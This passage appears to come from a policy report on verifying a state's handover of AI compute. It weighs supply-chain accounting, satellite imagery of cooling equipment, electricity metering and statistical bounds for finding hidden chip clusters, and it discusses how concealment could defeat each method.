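The method is weakest for chips that China makes itself. Huawei does not publish the kind of sales figures that Nvidia does, so Epoch AI has to combine estimates from outside analysts. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even so, at 4 percent Huawei would make 400,000 H100-equivalents for every ten million that Nvidia makes, and an estimate that was wrong by a quarter would miss 100,000. Counting finished data centers doesn't fill the gap, because so little information about Chinese clusters is public that the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available figures as lower bounds.

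ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks a count of chips from every source against an estimate of how much compute Chinese companies need to train and run their models. If the known chips could not have supplied that much compute, some must be missing from the count. But this comparison cannot reveal chips that are idle or that run secret models.

For now, imported parts give inspectors a partial check on Chinese production. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Huawei's bottleneck, so inspectors can estimate how much foreign HBM China has bought, add its small domestic output, and calculate how many chips Huawei could have finished. This check will become less reliable as Chinese memory makers expand and supply a larger share of the HBM.

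## Satellite images and cooling equipment

A supply-chain estimate may suggest that a laboratory has 100,000 more chips than it declared, but it won't show where they are. A large cluster needs a building, power and cooling, and much of the power and cooling equipment stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to find data centers in such images and estimate how many chips they hold.

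### Finding a site

Searching a whole country with high-resolution satellite images is expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). Even at $15, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $144 million. Governments with their own satellites don't pay these prices, but they still need people or software to examine the images.

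Epoch AI therefore starts with leads from news reports, company announcements, social media and existing databases. The New York Times, for example, reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi. Epoch AI's analysts knew the county but not the address, so they searched satellite images of the area and found buildings on a large patch of freshly cleared land. The buildings matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. The analysts also find some sites by accident. While looking for a Meta site in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

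To find an undeclared cluster, inspectors would need leads such as a tip from a former employee or an unexplained order for electrical transformers.

From above, a data hall can look much like a warehouse, with a large footprint and a flat, pale roof. Analysts tell them apart by the equipment outside:

| Equipment | How it looks from above | What it suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
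| Chillers and cooling towers | Boxes or blocks with round fans on top | How much heat the site can remove | Some data centers have no visible fans |
| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans | How much power the owner wants in a blackout | Many of the largest AI sites have backup for only part of their load |
| Substation | Gray slab with transformers and cables | How much power the grid can deliver | It may serve the neighbors, or stand inside a building |
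| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | How much power the site generates itself | Many sites rely on power plants elsewhere |

Permits can fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so American data centers normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number and size of the generators. It may also include blueprints and the owner's name. Other countries publish much less, and permits can be out of date if the owner changes its plans.

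### Watching construction

The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images with pixels about 10 meters on a side, which is sharp enough to show when someone clears land or finishes a large roof. Analysts need pixels of about 30 centimeters to count cooling fans, and they can use the free images to decide where to buy sharper ones.

Inspectors have time to notice a site while it is being built. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* dates the first land clearing at a Google site in Nebraska to November 2021 and estimates that the first building began operating in April 2024, more than two years later. Analysts inferred the 2024 date partly from the finished roof and the lack of further work outside. Inspectors can also look for missing equipment. In another site record, Epoch AI noted that one building still lacked chillers, without which it could not have run many chips.

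Old images are especially useful in a handover because they show sites as they were before the talks began. Inspectors may find a building that has since been re-roofed or sold. Images taken before a building had a roof can also show its foundations, from which analysts can sometimes estimate how many rows of racks the owner planned.

The Federation of American Scientists tested this kind of tracking on a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer, Khazna, had announced a 100-megawatt (MW) site with 20 data halls. The Federation compared eight images from May 2024 to November 2025 with the company's announcements. Khazna said on October 15, 2024 that work had started, and an image from the day before supported this. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The steelwork neared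 completion only around August.

Khazna may have meant something narrower by "steel structures", so the images don't prove that it lied, but they show that inspectors can't rely on announcements for when a site could have started running chips. Ajman was an easy test, because the analyst already knew where to look. The study concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and work better for tracking known ones.

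### From fans to chips

Epoch AI turns a picture of cooling equipment into a chip count in several steps. The analysts identify the type of equipment, count the units, and count or measure the fans. They then estimate how much heat each unit can remove, using a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. From this they calculate the IT power, which is the electricity that the servers, storage and network equipment can use:

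IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get the power for the whole site, analysts multiply IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch AI normally uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for others. The last step is to divide IT power by the power that each chip needs:

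chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for the rest of the server and network)

For Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, that overhead is about 1.74. If analysts don't know which chips a building holds, they infer the type from what the owner was buying shortly before it opened.

The OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, shows how uncertainty carries through the calculation. Epoch AI has six estimates of the power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Some of the estimates come from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. The table continues the calculation for the site's eight buildings, assuming a ratio of 1.4 and Blackwell chips that each draw 1,200 watts and equal 2.5 H100s.

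| Step | Low | Epoch AI's choice | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power per building | 139 MW | 147 MW | 190 MW |
| IT power per building | 99 MW | 105 MW | 136 MW |
| IT power, eight buildings | 794 MW | 840 MW | 1,086 MW |
| Chips | 380,000 | 402,000 | 520,000 |
| H100-equivalents | 0.95 million | 1.01 million | 1.30 million |

The middle column is close to Epoch AI's published totals for the site, 824 MW of IT power and 1.02 million H100-equivalents, and to the Financial Times' report of 400,000 chips. But the high estimate exceeds the low one by 140,000 chips, even though a great deal about this site is public. For a typical site, Epoch AI expects its figure for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For 402,000 chips, that would mean a range of about 287,000 to 563,000. Inspectors could not use such an estimate to detect 8,000 missing chips,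 but they could use it to show that a supposed warehouse is really a large data center.

The cooling model has done well in the few tests available. Its estimates were almost exact in the two cases where Epoch AI learned the true cooling capacity. One was a building at the Omaha site with seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gave 210.5 MW, and a permit implied about 212 MW. In other cases, Epoch AI had only another estimate to compare against, and the model's results were 77 to 118 percent of that value. Some of the model's early errors were larger, and Epoch AI adjusted it to fit the comparison data, so it may do worse at new sites. Product specifications suggest that it could be wrong by a factor of two.

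Even an accurate figure for cooling capacity can lead to a wrong chip count. Epoch AI credits each operating building at Omaha with 79 MW of IT power, less than half of what 210 MW of cooling could support. Spare towers might explain the difference, or one of the figures might be wrong. An inspector who finds twice as much cooling as the declared chips need should ask why, but the extra capacity alone is weak evidence of hidden chips.

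Analysts can also misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook the units at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts (GW), an unrealistic amount for the building. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

### Checking a running site

The Federation of American Scientists also studied xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which had about 200,000 chips. The analyst found three substations in an image from October 2025. The local utility had reported a capacity of 8 MW for one and planned 150 MW for another. The third was about the same size as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. That estimate was close to the utility's plan, although the second substation actually supplied 142 MW.

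The estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW. The study's author helped annotate Epoch AI's images, so the case is not a fully independent test of the method.

Counting turbines gave a more definite result. xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but by April 2025, photographs taken from an airplane had shown 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra ones. It later received approval for 15 permanent turbines, and the October satellite image showed 12. Images work well for checking a limit like this because turbines are large, outdoors and easy to count. A limit on chips would be much harder to check from above.

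### How much of the world is on the map

The 15 percent figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cited in July 2026 was already several months old. Epoch AI, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, originally described it as a share of the computing power that chip makers had delivered worldwide as of November 2025.

The map has grown since then. Epoch AI estimates that it covered 45 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on November 6, 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 78 percent. The Epoch AI directory lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW, most of them in the United States.

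The remaining 55 percent may be missing from the map for reasons other than secrecy. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. Many data centers of less than 100 MW are missing because nobody has yet looked for them or matched them to an owner. Most of the sites on the map have owners who announced them, applied for permits or attracted reporters, so 45 percent is not the chance that analysts would find a secret cluster.

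### What heat can reveal

An ordinary satellite photograph shows that a building has chillers but not whether they are running. Thermal infrared sensors can help because they measure the radiation surfaces give off, which varies with their temperature. They can't detect the chips through the roof, but they may detect a warm roof or the warm air around a chiller.

Comparing thermal images from different times of day helps distinguish a data center from other warm buildings. At midday, a 2,000-square-meter roof can receive about 2 MW of heat from the sun, which makes heat from inside harder to detect than at night. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data center may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. An office would usually cool down after people leave, but a cold store or a factory that runs around the clock might not.

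Resolution limits what older satellites can detect. The thermal pixels of the American satellite Landsat 8 are about 100 meters across, so each covers 10,000 square meters. A 10 MW data center can fit in a fifth of that area, and its heat would blend with its surroundings. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched on March 30, 2026, has 3.5-meter pixels, so about 160 of them would cover the same building. The Federation of American Scientists expects images this sharp to show useful details of data centers, but it did not test the idea in its study and recommended it for future research.

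Even a perfect heat measurement would not show what the chips are doing, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, whether it is training a secret model, answering customers' questions or mining cryptocurrency. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that satellites can distinguish AI data centers from others. Heat could still show that a supposedly empty hall is in use, which would be a good reason to inspect it.

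### The size at which images fail

Cooling equipment becomes less distinctive as a cluster gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten compared three sizes, using equipment makers' designs and a US government survey of commercial buildings:

| Cluster | Approximate power | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
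| 1,000 H100-equivalents | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices |
| 100 H100-equivalents | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of US commercial buildings |

A cluster of the largest of these sizes fits in about 2,000 square meters but may need a tall row of cooling towers on the ground beside it, which would look out of place next to such a small building. Among US commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters, 43 percent have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. That 3 percent is still a lot of buildings, because the United States has nearly six million commercial buildings. Analysts therefore have to judge the size of the towers as well as notice them.

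A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has chillers that would look normal on a hotel. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from more angles, but this doesn't help if there is no distinctive equipment to see. They also need access to the airspace, which a state that is hiding chips can refuse.

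Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them. The evidence for that figure is thin because it comes from a single open analysis, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the program found every data center above 10 MW in its test sample. It missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

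No site in that test fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. The program found every larger site, but Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many there were. With 95 percent confidence, finding 20 out of 20 would mean a true success rate of at least 86 percent, and finding 100 out of 100 would mean at least 97 percent. They also don't give a false-alarm rate. A program that wrongly flagged one building in 1,000 would produce 1,000 false leads in a search of a million buildings.

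The figure rests on one analysis. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but some larger ones might escape notice. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

The limit also depends on power more than on computing capacity, and newer chips do more with each megawatt. At Omaha, Epoch AI assigns 79 MW of IT power to every building but very different amounts of compute:

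| Building | Opening | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per 10 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2024 | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Third | June 2026 (estimate) | 111,000 | 14,000 |
| Fifth | July 2028 (projection) | 401,000 | 51,000 |

If the projection is right, by 2028 a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could need only about 2 MW of IT power. Clymer's program missed a site larger than that. A custodian should therefore set the search limit in megawatts and recalculate how much compute could be hidden below it with each new generation of chips.

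Deliberate concealment weakens the method further. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out disguised facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They call this part of their analysis very uncertain. Even without a disguise, the 8,000 H100s that could complete the year-long training run would be just below their detection limit.

### Underwater and underground sites

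A data center on the seabed needs no chillers or cooling towers, and ordinary satellite cameras can't see it at depths of 30 meters or more. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) considered how inspectors might detect an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would draw 150 to 200 MW and fill about 75 to 100 sealed capsules. Existing projects are far smaller. A partly submerged Chinese facility off Shanghai was running at 2.3 MW in May 2026.

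The water would carry away the heat that a thermal satellite might otherwise detect. Teague and colleagues estimate the warming with a simple balance:

temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of cluster × depth of mixing)

In nearly still water, 150 MW of heat would raise the temperature by about 0.7°C. In summer the rise could reach 2.4°C, because the heat might mix through only the top 10 meters. In most open coastal waters, currents would keep the change below the natural variation of 0.3 to 0.5°C. Satellites have tracked warm water from a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometers, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its heat at the surface. HotSat-2 would not solve this detection problem, because it lacks the pair of infrared channels that satellites use to measure sea temperature accurately.

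Underwater microphones might do somewhat better by picking up the hum of electrical transformers. Teague and colleagues estimate a detection range of about 5 to 20 kilometers, so the microphones would usually have to be inside the other state's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations make similar sounds, so inspectors would still have to confirm the source.

Construction would be much easier to notice. The capsules are steel pressure vessels, and building them takes skills similar to those needed for full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. About 60 ships worldwide can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the heavy power cables such a cluster would need. Optical satellites can photograph the shipyards. Radar satellites can track the ships at night and through cloud, and analysts can compare the radar images with the ships' tracking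 signals to find any that have switched off their transponders.

Maintenance might expose the site again. Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly about every three hours, and training at this scale involves a lot of manual work, such as cleaning optical connections. Less than 1 percent of the servers in Microsoft's underwater experiment failed in two years, but the capsule contained no GPUs, and staff could not repair failed machines until they raised it.

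This evidence is more useful for a continuing agreement than for a one-time handover. If workers finished laying the cable before anyone began watching, inspectors would have to search old images and shipping records or wait for a maintenance visit. But Teague and colleagues think underwater sites are an unlikely way to hide compute, because they would be expensive and hard to maintain. They expect underground sites and ordinary-looking industrial buildings to be more practical.

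Satellite images are most useful for finding an underground site during construction, when they may show digging, new roads, heaps of rock or power lines. They are less useful if the tunnel or mine already existed, or if the work has an innocent explanation. The finished site still has to release heat, but its vents may look like those of a mine or factory, and the rock hides the data hall. Scher and Thiergart note that governments already use geophysical sensors to detect underground construction. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these sensors to have weaknesses similar to those of other remote methods, but do not estimate the smallest site the sensors could detect.

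Baker and colleagues recommend combining satellite and aerial images with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors would have to be allowed inside a suspected underground cluster, since even a very sharp image of the entrance would not show how many chips are there.

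## Electricity use as a check on declarations and a sign of hidden clusters

A cluster in a mine or behind a false wall still needs electricity while it runs. At a declared site, inspectors can compare the power coming in with what the listed chips should need. Elsewhere, they can look for customers who use electricity the way a cluster does. Both checks require knowing how much power a chip uses.

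### From chips to megawatts

A chip's rated power covers only the chip. The server around it also contains ordinary processors, network cards and power supplies, the racks need switches and storage, and the building needs cooling:

site power = number of chips × power per chip × server overhead × switch and storage overhead × cooling overhead

Published power figures for the same cluster differ partly because they count different equipment. Scher and Thiergart put 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW, which covers only the servers. Nvidia's *Planning a Data Center Deployment* gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts (kW) for an eight-chip H100 server, or 1,275 watts per chip, which comes to 127.5 MW for 100,000 chips. Patel and Nishball (2024), in *100,000 H100 Clusters*, start from the same 1,275 watts (700 for the chip and 575 for the rest of the server), add about 10 percent for switches, storage and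 other equipment, and arrive at about 150 MW. Adding 10 percent gives only about 140 MW, so the rest of the gap is probably rounding.

Neither figure includes cooling. Patel and Nishball also estimate that the cluster would use 1.59 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 182 MW, which allows for cooling.

The table extends the calculation to the site's main meter and repeats it for two newer Nvidia chips. It uses Epoch AI's cooling overhead of 1.4 at peak load.

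| Watts per chip, including | H100 | Blackwell (GB200) | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | 700 | 1,200 | 2,300 |
| Server | 1,275 | 1,840 | 3,190 |
| Switches and storage | 1,400 | 2,090 | 3,640 |
| Cooling and other losses | 1,960 | 2,930 | 5,100 |
| **Total for 100,000 chips** | **196 MW** | **293 MW** | **510 MW** |

The Rubin column is the least certain. Tom's Hardware reported the 2,300-watt figure before Nvidia had confirmed it, and the server figure comes from Hashrate Index, which lists a 72-chip rack at about 230 kW, or 190 kW in a lower-power setting. The other overheads in the column are Blackwell figures. Rubin racks can use cooling water as warm as 45°C, so many sites may not need chillers and may use less power than the table suggests.

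Cooling overhead varies a lot between buildings. For the ratio of a site's total power to the power its computing equipment uses, the Uptime Institute assumes a yearly average of 1.3 for AI systems, compared with about 1.6 for data centers worldwide. Epoch AI's *Estimation* cites an average of 1.14 for specialized AI sites in 2023. 100,000 H100s could therefore draw between 160 and 224 MW, depending on the building.

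Chips also rarely reach their rated power. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), Latif, Newkirk and colleagues trained image and language models on an eight-chip H100 server. The server never drew more than about 8.4 kW, 18 percent below its rating, even with the chips almost fully busy. At that power, the servers for 10,000 H100s would draw 10.5 MW, close to the 10 MW that Koopmanschap and Barten use. With switches, storage and cooling, the site's meter would show between 13 and 18 MW.

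### Checking a declared site

Suppose one site declares 50,000 H100s. By the table's figures, they should draw 98 MW at full load, but the meter shows a steady 137 MW, enough for 70,000. Metered power limits how many chips could be running:

fewest chips = (metered power − power for other equipment) ÷ highest plausible power per chip

most chips = metered power ÷ lowest plausible power per chip

If the laboratory blames poor cooling, inspectors can assume an overhead of 1.6. The 50,000 chips would then draw 112 MW, leaving 25 MW unexplained, enough for about 11,000 more chips. The site must have at least 61,000 H100s or some other large load, such as a hall of ordinary servers. Inspectors can follow the cables to find out which. If the chips draw only what Latif and colleagues measured and the cooling is excellent, the site could have as many as 104,000 H100s.

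A reading that matches the declaration is much weaker evidence. If the meter showed 98 MW, the same formulas would allow anything from 44,000 to 75,000 running chips, so up to 25,000 could be missing from the list. Power limits add to the uncertainty. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* claims that the company's power-management software can fit up to 40 percent more chips into the same power supply. If that held at this site, 70,000 chips could run on the power meant for 50,000.

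Inspectors can narrow the range by measuring power per chip at the site. During the freeze on movements, they could put their own meters on the cables to the server rooms, so that the readings exclude cooling. They could then ask the operator to run a known workload on every declared chip at once. The operator might switch off any hidden chips before the test, so inspectors should also get the utility's records for the previous year. If the whole site draws 98 MW with the declared chips at full load, but drew 137 MW for most of the previous year, other equipment was running then.

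This check still misses spare chips in storage and undercounts idle ones, which draw only a fraction of their full power. Inspectors also have to average their readings over days, because AI sites have unusually unsteady loads. SemiAnalysis cites a Google Cloud chart in which power swings by about 15 MW at an AI data center and 1.5 MW at an ordinary cloud site. A 15 MW swing is like switching about 7,600 H100s on or off. Nvidia explains that some of its newer systems smooth these swings by storing energy in the power supplies and by running a "burner" that keeps chips drawing power when their work pauses. At such a site, high power use doesn't prove that the chips are doing useful work.

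Swings in a site's power use can help inspectors tell what its chips are doing. When thousands of chips train one model, they calculate and then exchange results, drawing less power during the exchange. This cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates how this cycle would appear at a site's main meter. The cycle speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links clog, so the paper uses a method from sonar that can follow a drifting frequency. With at least two readings a second, the method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

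A 1 percent false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day at an honest site, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also tested a rule that combines a full day of data and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. They tried eight ways to disguise training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the method. It hid training in up to 73 percent of the five-minute periods, but the day-long rule still caught at least 87 percent of these runs. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the compute needed for training by 93 to 267 percent, which would stretch the year-long run on 8,000 H100s to roughly two to four years.

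All these results come from simulated data. The main tests assume that the power supply passes the swings to the meter unchanged, but Nvidia's energy storage is designed to prevent that. Other machinery with a similar cycle can also trigger an alarm. The simulated training run used 90 percent of the site's AI power, so the tests provide little evidence about detecting a small secret run inside a large data center.

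### Searching the grid

A utility has each customer's address and electricity use, often recorded every 15 to 60 minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest looking for a high, continuous load that hardly changes between day and night. Most commercial buildings use much less at night. Grid connection requests can provide an earlier lead, because a customer who wants 10 MW usually has to apply well before installing any chips. Inspectors could check each large request against the declared sites, though an owner who moves into an old factory may not need a new connection.

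Too many honest customers also have steady loads. For data centers alone, Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 sites above 10 MW worldwide and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The estimate is now old, and its count of sites above 10 MW was probably too low even then because it left out many company-owned and Chinese sites. SemiAnalysis bases its forecasts on more than 3,500 data centers in North America, but that total includes sites still under development and isn't divided by size, so it can't replace the 2023 figures.

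Many other customers look similar to a cluster in electricity records. A 10 MW cluster could be mistaken for a paper mill, a chemical plant or a university campus. At 1 MW, similar customers include large hospitals, hotels, cold stores and telephone exchanges.

Nobody has published a count of these customers, but total electricity use limits how many there can be. American businesses and factories use roughly 2,400 terawatt-hours a year, an average of about 270,000 MW, so at most 270,000 customers could average 1 MW. The real number must be much lower, because larger and smaller customers use most of that power. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of US customers resembling a 0.1 MW cluster in the millions. That is probably too high, since two million such customers would use about three-quarters of the 270,000 MW.

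The table uses more cautious guesses for a country the size of the United States. In it, ten hidden clusters of each size exist, and a computer program searching the records flags nine of the ten and 1 percent of the look-alikes.

| Cluster | Look-alike customers (assumed) | False alarms | Share of flagged sites that are hidden clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 3,000 | 30 | 23 percent |
| 1 MW | 50,000 | 500 | 1.8 percent |
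| 0.1 MW | 500,000 | 5,000 | 0.2 percent |

At 1 MW, inspectors would have to visit 509 addresses to find nine clusters. Ten teams visiting one address a day would need about ten weeks, which is feasible for an important handover. At 0.1 MW, the same teams would need two years. An owner could therefore make the search much harder by splitting a cluster among small sites.

Inspectors could clear many addresses without a visit because the occupant, such as a hospital, has an obvious reason to use power all night. But they would then miss a cluster hidden in the hospital's basement. Changes in use are a better clue than the type of occupant. A warehouse whose load jumps from 50 kW to 1 MW and stays there needs an explanation, while a cold store that has drawn 1 MW for twenty years probably doesn't.

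Satellite images can shorten the list further, but many false alarms would remain after both searches, because hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have both the chillers and the steady loads of a 1 MW cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten treat images and power records as independent evidence, since a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of electricity, but this overlap makes the two less independent than that suggests.

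### What the search for cryptocurrency mines found

Cryptocurrency mines, like AI clusters, run many processors day and night, and authorities have looked for them through their electricity use. Malaysia's national utility, Tenaga Nasional, found 13,827 premises that had used electricity illegally for mining between 2020 and August 2025. Eng reports in *RM4.57 bil in power stolen for crypto mining since 2020, Parliament told* that this cost the company 4.57 billion ringgit, about $1.1 billion.

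Tenaga keeps a database of suspected premises and their owners or tenants, and uses it to plan inspections and joint raids with other authorities. It has also installed smart meters that can reveal tampering and, in a pilot project, meters on the transformers that supply whole neighborhoods. The Vibes (2025) explains that the transformer meters help identify "energy gaps". The calculation resembles a nuclear material balance:

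energy gap = energy through the transformer − energy on customers' meters − expected losses

If a transformer delivers 1,000 kW but customers' meters record 850 kW, and the wires should lose 30 kW, then the remaining 120 kW may be going to someone who has bypassed a meter.

The Malaysian mines were small, with an average loss of about $80,000 per site. If electricity cost 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and each mine ran for a year, an average mine drew roughly 90 kW, about as much as the smallest cluster in the table. Authorities can therefore find thousands of sites of that size, but they found these because the miners were stealing electricity. Malaysia has no specific law against mining, and the offense was tampering with or bypassing meters, as *TNB loses RM4.6b to crypto theft* explains. If the operator of a hidden AI cluster pays for its electricity, there is no gap between the energy supplied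 and the energy billed. The total also excludes mines that Tenaga missed, so it can't be used to calculate a detection rate.

In the United States, the Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The sites averaged 75 MW, and the largest had up to 500 MW. Most large mines have little reason to hide. Neither case tested the search that a handover would need, which is for a cluster of 1 to 10 MW whose owner pays for its power and lies about its purpose.

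### Power that the records miss

The simplest way to evade a search of utility records is to generate electricity on site. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale. On-site generation is also becoming normal, which makes a large building without a matching grid connection less suspicious. TBPN Digest (2026), summarizing research by SemiAnalysis, reports that at least 12 manufacturers have won orders of more than 400 MW for gas-powered generation at US data centers. One of them, South Korea's Doosan, is supplying about two gigawatts to xAI.

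Generators need fuel, and fuel deliveries leave their own records. A 10 MW cluster running on diesel would burn about 65,000 liters a day, or two tanker loads, and the deliveries would be hard to explain at a quiet warehouse. A 1 MW cluster would need a tanker only every four or five days, about as often as many filling stations do. If the generators use piped gas, inspectors can search the gas company's accounts as they would the electricity company's. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of a state using naval reactors, which can run for years without refueling.

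A large factory's electricity use can hide a cluster, even without on-site generators. If a metal smelter draws 400 MW, a 10 MW cluster on the same connection would raise its electricity use by only 2.5 percent, which a small rise in production could also do. To find the cluster, inspectors would need a separate meter on each cable inside the factory.

More efficient chips make every search harder because the same training run draws less power. The 8,000 H100s that could complete the year-long training run would draw about 16 MW, while 3,200 Blackwell chips would provide the same computing power with about 9 MW. Epoch AI assumes that computing speed per watt will improve 1.26-fold a year, while Scher and Thiergart give about 1.6-fold. Three years of improvement at those rates would reduce the 16 MW needed with H100s to about 8 MW or 4 MW, respectively.

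The search also depends on utilities, and a state that hands over its compute may own them. State control of the grid can be very effective against private owners. Kyrgyzstan, for example, disconnected all its mining farms in November 2025, according to ForkLog. But a state that controls the grid could also hide its own secret cluster by removing it from the customer list and reporting its electricity as ordinary losses in the wires. In a region that uses 1,000 MW, raising the reported losses from 5 to 6 percent would conceal 10 MW. Inspectors would need their own meters at substations and a reliable estimate of the actual losses to check for this.

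## How much compute could still be hidden

Accounts, satellite images and electricity records each leave room for hidden chips, but together they can limit how many there could be. The hidden remainder is the largest amount of compute that could still be undeclared, given all the evidence. To find it, inspectors start with everything the state could have acquired and subtract what they have seen or traced. Then they estimate how likely their searches would be to miss the rest.

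### An upper bound from the accounts

Suppose a state hands over its compute. Inspectors estimate from supply-chain records that it acquired 1 million H100-equivalents, and they are 90 percent sure the true figure is between 900,000 and 1.1 million. They have verified 880,000 at declared sites, after allowing for missing chips that a clean random sample could have overlooked. Documents from outside the state account for another 60,000 that it exported or destroyed.

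possible undeclared compute = estimated stock − verified chips − explained losses

| H100-equivalents | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated stock | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,100,000 |
| Verified chips | −880,000 | −880,000 | −880,000 |
| Explained losses | −60,000 | −60,000 | −60,000 |
| **Possible undeclared compute** | **−40,000** | **60,000** | **160,000** |

The negative figure means the low estimate must be wrong, because inspectors have already accounted for more chips than that. The best guess is that 60,000 chips are hidden, but the upper bound comes from the high column. There is only a 5 percent chance that the state acquired more than 1.1 million chips, so inspectors can be 95 percent confident that it has hidden no more than 160,000. That many chips could finish in about 18 days the training run that takes 8,000 H100s a year.

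Most of the bound comes from uncertainty about the stock. If inspectors could estimate the stock to within 3 percent, as Epoch AI did for CoreWeave, the bound would fall to 90,000 without any building searches. For a real state, the bound could be far higher. Epoch AI's estimate of the chips smuggled into China has a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and an upper end of 1.6 million. Even if China declared the median number and inspectors verified every declared chip, another 940,000 could be missing from the declaration.

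The bound doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a state can't evade it by hiding them better. But the estimate relies on production records, which the state could falsify, and this is a serious possibility if it makes its own chips.

### What the searches add

Searches that find nothing don't change the accounts, but they make some ways of hiding the chips less likely. Suppose inspectors have studied satellite images and electricity records, invited informants to come forward, and found no undeclared cluster. The table gives the chance that each method would have found one disguised cluster. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones.

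| Size in H100-equivalents | Satellites | Electricity | Informants | All miss it, if independent | All miss it, if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70% | 60% | 50% | 6% | 30% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 40% | 40% | 18% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 77% | 90% |
| 100 | 0% | 1% | 3% | 96% | 97% |

If the three methods fail independently, inspectors can multiply their individual chances of missing a cluster to get the chance that all three miss it. For the largest cluster, that gives 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6 percent. If the methods fail together, any cluster that escapes satellites, the best method, also escapes the other two, so the chance of missing the largest cluster is 30 percent.

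Now suppose that before the search, inspectors saw a one-in-five chance of a hidden cluster of a given size. The calculation used earlier for the laboratory's possible tenth site gives the chance that remains after they find nothing:

| Size in H100-equivalents | Before the search | After, if independent | After, if they fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 20% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 10,000 | 20% | 4.3% | 11% |
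| 1,000 | 20% | 16% | 18% |
| 100 | 20% | 19% | 20% |

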